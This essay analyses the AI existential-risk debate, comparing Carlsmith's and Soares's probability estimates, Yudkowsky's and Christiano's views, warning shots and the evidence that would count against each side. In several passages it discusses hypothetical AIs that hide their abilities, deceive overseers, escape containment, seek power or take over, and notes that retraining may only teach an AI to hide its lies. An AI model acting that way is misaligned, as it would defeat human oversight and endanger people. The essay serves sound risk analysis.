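Here each *r* is how many times more likely that piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone begins with a 20% chance of catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then find five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Together these multiply the odds by 32, which makes them 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. None of the five is decisive alone, but together they justify being quite confident. This reasoning is the best defence of what Bensinger told Chalmers.

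But this multiplication can give too high an answer if people overlook connections between the lines of evidence, just as a staged estimate can come out too low if they overlook connections between its stages. Suppose the five pieces amount to only two, because the others repeat the same assumption about how AIs pursue goals. The odds then rise by a factor of only four, to 1 to 1, or 50%.

To check a claim of high confidence, a reader therefore needs some idea of the starting probability, the weight of each line of evidence and how much the lines overlap. Bensinger's ten reasons include none of these. Geologists didn't publish numerical weights either, but other people could examine the fossils and magnetic readings, and most of them eventually agreed. Carlsmith's reviewers all read the same arguments and gave overall probabilities from almost zero to more than 77%. Bensinger seems to have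 accepted this limitation, since he wrote that he didn't expect other people to be "similarly confident based on such a quick overview".

A commenter on *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* found the pessimists' picture of inner alignment plausible but couldn't see how anyone could be over 95% sure of it, because the pessimists' reasons "often just seem to push the intuition one step further back". For example, Yudkowsky explains why he expects training to fail by saying that accepting correction is "anti-natural" for a capable planner, but readers still have to guess how unnatural it is and whether good training could overcome it.

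The commenter thought that if the question was this hard, nobody should be strongly confident of disaster. Another reader pointed out that this applies only to disasters that depend on inner misalignment. The correction is fair, but someone who relied on other routes to disaster would have to say how likely those were.

Aryeh Englander raised the same difficulty with Yudkowsky in a conversation that Bensinger quotes in the essay for MIRI. Englander thought he understood the main arguments but not why some people were so sure. Yudkowsky replied that if you have a theory that your rocket will explode, being unsure how rockets work is no reason to expect a safe landing. Englander accepted this for uncertainty within Yudkowsky's picture of AI, but he was asking about the chance that the picture itself was wrong.

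The distinction makes a large difference to the numbers. Suppose Yudkowsky's picture implies a 99% chance of catastrophe and the alternatives imply 10% on average. Someone who is 80% sure of his picture should put the chance of catastrophe at about 81%:

(0.8 × 0.99) + (0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 81%

To reach 95%, they would have to be about 96% sure that his picture was right.

Yudkowsky answered that any doomed world would contain people claiming it wasn't doomed, so their existence alone shouldn't make him more hopeful. He is right, since evidence that is equally likely either way shouldn't change anyone's mind. But some people would probably predict doom in a safe world too. An outsider therefore learns little from the existence of either group and has to compare their arguments, which is what Englander was trying to do.

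### What MIRI published next

MIRI later put Yudkowsky's list on its own site with a new introduction, in which he briefly explains orthogonality and instrumental convergence. In 2022 he had left both to other introductory texts. He calls the basic argument "extremely simple": people will probably soon build AI far smarter than themselves, and that seems very dangerous. The document is about the second of these claims.

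He traces it to three sources: orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the technical difficulty of giving an AI the right goals. He explicitly infers from the first two together that alignment is a critical problem. A newcomer can now see that the numbered items are mostly reasons why people may fail to solve it.

The introduction still leaves the gap that Bensinger found. Yudkowsky illustrates instrumental convergence with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and concludes that any AGI that doesn't ultimately care about human welfare would very likely want to wipe out humanity. The example works because the AI pursues its single goal without limit, but the introduction doesn't argue that real AIs will do the same.

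In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title clearly states their conclusion, and because the claim is conditional, they don't have to predict when anyone will build it. Carlsmith and Soares had made little progress on that question in 2021. The title also omits the qualifiers "very likely" and "strong default", which makes it much stronger than the conclusion of Bensinger's five premises.

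The book gave critics something to answer, but it didn't convince all of them that a standard argument existed. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that they wanted to engage with their critics but that "there is no standard argument to respond to". They responded to the book because they considered Yudkowsky the field's central figure. They have a stake in the matter, since they work at the AI company Mechanize, and their critics say its work will destroy the world. Chalmers had no such stake, and he had run into the same problem two and a half years earlier.

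### What philosophers cite

When Thorstad introduces the case for existential risk, he cites books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, reports by Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, and several academic papers. He then reconstructs the argument from Carlsmith's premises. He doesn't mention Yudkowsky's list in the introduction, though he later cites a 2015 mathematical result about power-seeking that Soares co-wrote. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also takes the case for risk from writers such as Bostrom, Russell and Carlsmith.

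Two papers are too few to represent the field, but Carlsmith is an understandable choice for a philosopher. Thorstad wanted to reject particular premises, and Carlsmith had already numbered them. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* reports another explanation, from the economist Robin Hanson. He says that small groups with surprising beliefs tend to develop their own language. Outsiders don't bother to learn it, so they object to the belief in general terms without addressing the group's specific arguments.

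A critic who uses Carlsmith's version avoids the private language, but the pessimists can reply that the critic has refuted somebody else's argument. Thorstad's point about robbing banks is a good objection to the claim that AIs will want power at any cost. It doesn't directly address Bensinger's claim that most plans for achieving something extremely difficult are deadly, whatever the planner is like.

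The sceptics have no canonical statement either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reports that hardly any scholarly work develops their position systematically, so it takes its three arguments against worrying from popular media.

Some philosophers have written their own reconstructions of the case. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, use only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper sorts the ways people might survive into four "survival stories". Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming that powerful, or people might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

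Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing after the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 80% each, it is about 41%. This is another staged estimate, and Soares's warning about middling probabilities applies to it. But the paper also makes readers say what they expect to save them, as Soares had asked. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a published reply, welcomes this reversal of the usual starting point. The reversal shouldn't change the correct probability, but it may help people notice when they have assumed that humanity will survive.

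Critics of the paper concentrated on the second premise. One doubted that instrumental convergence was enough to show that powerful AI would destroy humanity, which is close to Thorstad's objection. Cappelen and colleagues responded by questioning whether people could deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves, and noted that they were considering the possibility of failure over thousands of years. Bensinger's conclusion is about the first five years, so someone could accept the whole two-premise argument and still think his conclusion is very unlikely.

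*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies the ways AI could be involved in killing everyone, partly by whether humans help cause the catastrophe and how many do. Such a classification makes it harder to overlook a route, which was the fault Soares found in Carlsmith's premises, but it doesn't show how likely any route is.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists ten separate arguments and their premises, with a short summary and some counterarguments for each. A reader can therefore reject a step in one argument and still be persuaded by another. The argument about AI agents begins with the claim that people will build systems that pursue goals autonomously, which is very close to the claim Bensinger could not find a good source for.

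## What the two sides disagree about once the form is set aside

Carlsmith and Soares assigned probabilities to the same three premises, so the gap between their totals, 5% and 77%, must come from those probabilities. Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. The table shows how many times higher Soares's probability is for each premise and how much of the gap that explains. The shares are calculated with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

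| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares ÷ Carlsmith | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 | 9% |
| Alignment is much harder than building something misaligned but attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 | 35% |
| The misaligned systems disempower humanity | 20% | 95% | 4.8 | 55% |

Switching from three premises to six lowered Soares's total from 77% to 69%. That drop is less than 4% of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's on the same scale. Even if the effect were several times stronger for Carlsmith, it would explain only a small part of their disagreement.

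The gap looks different when we compare each man's reasons for expecting humanity to avoid this kind of catastrophe. The next table divides the chance of safety among those reasons, in percentage points.

| Why there is no such catastrophe by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems don't become feasible | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| They do, but alignment isn't so much harder | 42 | 4 | 38 |
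| Alignment is much harder, but people still avoid disaster | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 95 | 23 | 72 |

Alignment now accounts for over half the gap, and what happens afterwards for only a fifth. The ranking changes because Carlsmith thinks the last question will probably never arise. His figures imply only a 23% chance that dangerous systems become feasible and are also hard to align. But someone who accepts Soares's first two figures will get an overall probability of 16% with Carlsmith's answer to the last question and 77% with Soares's.

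Their disagreement about when APS systems will arrive contributes least to the ratio between their totals. If APS systems become feasible by 2070, the totals are even further apart, at 7% for Carlsmith and 90% for Soares. Soares argued that people used to say AGI was far off because machines couldn't recognise images or play Go, and that by 2021 the obstacles they could still name had become vague. Carlsmith replied that people have reasons to devise clearer tests as AI improves. He also compared AI to copying a human brain in software, which may be less than half done after 50 years of good neuroscience.

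Soares admitted to exaggerating slightly. He expected some kinds of theorem-proving only "just before the end", but he didn't specify which, so this is hard to check against later results in mathematics. He also said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. He evidently thought people could use the extra time well, and much of the remaining disagreement is about how much they can learn in the time they have.

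### What people can learn before the first critical try

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares wrote that making an AI's good behaviour carry over to the real world would require some mastery of what happens inside it. He expected that mastery to come slowly. He didn't count on much help from AI, because he thought any AI able to contribute significantly to AI research would arrive when the danger was already close. He thought how well people had prepared by then mattered more than whether they had three months or three years left.

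Carlsmith thought it was misleading to imagine developers pressing a "big red deploy button" with almost no idea what would happen. They can give a new system to a few users first and withdraw access if they see a problem. He also expected adoption to be slow, as it was with electricity, and doubted that an army would put its first advanced AI in charge of its nuclear weapons. He accepted that any of these steps could be the fatal one, but he wanted people to estimate the danger of each step in light of what they would know by then.

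Christiano is more hopeful that AI will help with alignment research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he predicts that AI will suggest research ideas, spot problems with them and propose changes well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he expects it to speed up alignment research greatly too. He grants that AIs might also fail to solve alignment. His argument depends on AI speeding up alignment research roughly as much as it speeds up the research that makes AI more dangerous.

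Christiano thinks an AI is unlikely to hide its abilities until it could win, because developers keep selecting during training for systems that do impressive things. He therefore expects people to have seen AIs do slightly less impressive things before any AI can design molecular machines.

In a later essay, *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith linked the first critical try to the moment when AIs gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if they try. Until then, people might catch AIs attempting to take over and learn from it. He also pointed out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time. They landed on the moon, for example, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. He thought a core part of the worry about AI was that such practice might not be possible.

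Yudkowsky also used spacecraft to make his case in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026), but he chose ones that failed. NASA knew the physics its Mars Observer probe depended on and had learned from earlier probes, but it still lost contact three days before Mars Observer was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth hadn't reproduced those months of slow leaking in zero gravity.

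Another of his examples is about correcting mistakes. Engineers had sensibly designed the Viking 1 Mars lander to receive software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent one to help its ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they could never send another. The equivalent with AI would be an error that leaves people unable to retrain the system or switch it off.

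Yudkowsky accepts that NASA learned a lot from earlier probes, but says the lessons weren't enough. The moon landing shows that practice is sometimes enough, so these examples can't show how well it will work for AI. A commenter on *Irretrievability* thought the real disagreement was about how much would carry over from weaker systems to dangerous ones, and that Yudkowsky's arguments couldn't determine how much.

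Another commenter asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would also have only one try. If so, its first attempt might fail for the same sort of reason that a new probe does. This supports Carlsmith's hope of catching AIs in the act. But someone else doubted that a failed attempt would lead people to prevent later ones for long.

### Between a trillion dollars of damage and extinction

People have already survived disasters on the scale of Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold. He cites damage estimates of about $770 billion for Chernobyl and $16 trillion for COVID-19 in the United States alone. Soares remarked that a trillion dollars isn't a huge amount these days and offered to use ten trillion instead.

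Soares doubted there would be many warning shots on this scale because he expected abilities to rise suddenly, so the exact cost mattered little to him. He extended his comparison with six-year-olds by supposing that a million hours of their work is useless for some task, but a million hours of work by 14-year-olds is enough. If AI is improving in steps as large as the one from a rat to a monkey, it might go from useless to sufficient in a weekend. Soares himself called this a bad analogy. It illustrates what a sudden jump would look like, but gives no reason to expect one in the abilities that matter.

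Carlsmith thought the most convincing stories of sudden takeover relied on nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking ability. He found it harder to tell one in which an AI used only persuasion, economic success or conventional weapons. In his report, he also stressed that an AI can be better than humans without being able to do anything it likes. Such an AI could do enormous harm and still fail to take over. It may need computing power, factories or laboratory workers that it can't get without attracting attention. If it relies on hacking, it has to beat the defences that exist at the time, which other AIs may have improved.

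Carlsmith's premise also counts the combined damage from many AI systems. A thousand failures costing a billion dollars each would reach the threshold even if no system came close to overpowering humanity. Soares's argument is much stronger for one system whose abilities rise quickly than for accumulated damage. Still, a thousand separate accidents might alarm people less than a single huge one.

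Soares could be right that warnings will be scarce even if he is wrong about sudden jumps. Carlsmith notes in his report that an AI able to see why power would be useful may soon also understand that people will stop it if it acts too early. AIs might therefore seek power openly only for a short time, or never, even if their abilities grow slowly. In a comment reproduced under *Irretrievability*, the researcher Sam Marks was more hopeful that AIs might try to deceive people before they were good at it.

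### COVID-19 and Chernobyl

Soares called COVID-19 a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics, and predicted that society would fail to act on it. His test was whether governments would stop gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. He thought this research had large risks, doubtful benefits and only a handful of academics defending it. If governments couldn't ban it, he saw little reason to expect them to restrain AI, which has enormous business interests behind it. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling.

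In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares wrote that he had advised people in the effective altruism movement to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI, and that he thought they had so far achieved "approximately nothing". He had some sympathy with the reply that their advisers would be more senior and influential by the time AI became dangerous, but he doubted that sensible advisers had much effect.

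Several commenters thought he was too gloomy. The US government had dropped a plan to spend $30 billion on pandemic preparedness, but one commenter found signs that smaller sums were going ahead. Another, based in Britain, felt after the pandemic that it was easy to influence policy. A third listed cases where governments had acted strongly, including responding to the September 11 attacks, dealing with the Y2K computer bug and tracking dangerous asteroids.

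A defender of Soares replied that AGI is a much harder problem than any of these, so a government would have to perform better than any government ever has. This claim is harder to refute than the claim that governments ignore warnings, because no past success could count against it.

Carlsmith preferred to look at nuclear power. The accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island did much less damage than COVID-19, but accidents like these contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States. He thought this reduction may have done more harm than good, but that overreacting could be useful with AI. He also mentioned human cloning, which people have mostly avoided for ethical reasons. As a counterexample, he cited climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus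 in the 1980s.

The amount of damage a disaster does seems to be a poor guide to how strongly people respond. Everyone could see that a reactor had failed at Chernobyl, and countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead. People still argue about where COVID-19 came from, so it made a weaker case against laboratory research. An AI disaster with an obvious cause would be more like Chernobyl, but companies and armies might have no acceptable substitute for AI.

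The two men came closest to agreeing about an extreme scenario. Carlsmith imagined an AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before humans regain control by turning off the internet. He expected this to lead to research bans and even threats to bomb countries that built large computing centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's minds, but he didn't expect it to happen, because the AI would have to be capable of that much harm and no more.

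### What a laboratory would do

Soares expected developers to handle the final stage badly. In one example, they find an AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans stop appearing. Others warn that this has only hidden the problem, but the developers carry on. In another example, employees who can see that a system is misaligned have too little influence to stop the project. He compared the future to *Catch-22*, a war story full of bungling, rather than *Saving Private Ryan*, in which soldiers dutifully carry out a clear mission.

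Carlsmith thought that if Demis Hassabis of DeepMind or Sam Altman of OpenAI saw an AI making such plans, the alarm would be far greater than Soares imagined. He was less sure about subtler signs of bad intentions, and he said the alarm would also depend on how hard companies were racing. He suggested using this case to turn their general disagreement about human competence into specific predictions.

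A company could also do what both men expected. It might stop work in alarm for a month, then retrain the model until it passes every test. Carlsmith warns in his report that this could fail, because penalising an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. The model would then look safer without being safer. A company's requirements for using the model again are therefore better evidence than how alarmed it seems at first.

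A careful company might not be enough, either. A commenter on the 2021 exchange described a scenario in which the leading company honestly panics and halts, but a rival that doesn't understand the danger deploys its own system. Someone else replied that this would still be better than the leading company finding excuses to continue.

### What would count against each side

The fact that humanity is still here tells us little about who is right. Suppose one spreads Soares's 77% evenly over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, and does the same with Carlsmith's 5%. The chance of getting through the first five years is then about 92% on Soares's figures and 99.5% on Carlsmith's. Someone who thought in 2021 that the two were equally likely to be right should have moved only slightly towards Carlsmith:

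0.995 / (0.995 + 0.92) ≈ 52%

If most of the risk comes later, the change should be even smaller.

No AI failure has yet cost anything like a trillion dollars, but good behaviour by existing systems doesn't refute the pessimists. According to an article in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about hypothetical systems that would think far better than any human, not existing ones.

Smaller incidents can still be informative. Carlsmith counts it as a warning shot if an early, fairly weak AI breaks out of a contained environment or gets resources without permission. Such an incident can show whether a laboratory changes its methods and whether governments take notice, though not whether people would survive a trillion-dollar failure. The table lists observations that each man could reasonably accept as evidence against his view.

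| Question | Evidence against Soares | Evidence against Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Do lessons from weaker AI carry over? | Fixes developed on weak systems keep working on much stronger ones | Problems that researchers thought they had fixed keep returning in stronger systems |
| Is there a wide range between serious damage and extinction? | AI does over a trillion dollars of damage and people regain control | AI abilities jump from fairly harmless to overwhelming in controlled tests |
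| Does the world react? | Governments agree on strict limits after an incident and keep them despite business opposition | A major incident leads to no lasting restrictions |
| Does a laboratory react? | A company keeps a profitable model out of use until it can explain what went wrong | A company retrains a model until the warning signs disappear, then deploys it |

The question about damage is unfair to Soares in one respect, because a single trillion-dollar failure that people survived would count heavily against him. The clearest proof that he was right would be a catastrophe that left nobody to record it, so he could hope only for indirect evidence in his favour.

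Some of these questions are easier to settle than others. A commenter on *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* asked Soares whether he would become more hopeful if governments restricted gain-of-function research within a year. Another commenter had opened a prediction market, then at 7%, on whether some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

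Yudkowsky's 2022 list contains little that can be scored for accuracy on any of the four questions. He gives no figure for how much researchers will learn from weaker systems, how often AI failures will stop short of extinction, or how likely companies are to ignore warning signs. He does give numbers for how soon other groups will catch up with the first one able to destroy the world, but nobody can test that prediction until the first group has that ability.

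Christiano thinks that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions over the previous decade, many would have been less accurate than those of people more like Christiano. He gives two examples of predictions he considers wrong. Yudkowsky bet that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, a particle they later found, and expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Neither example is much evidence about warning shots or how well safety lessons carry over.

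Christiano's forecasts can be vague too. He expects people to see slightly less impressive AI before they see AI that can design molecular machines, but he doesn't say how much less impressive. A step he considers slight might be the one Soares expects AI to take in a weekend.
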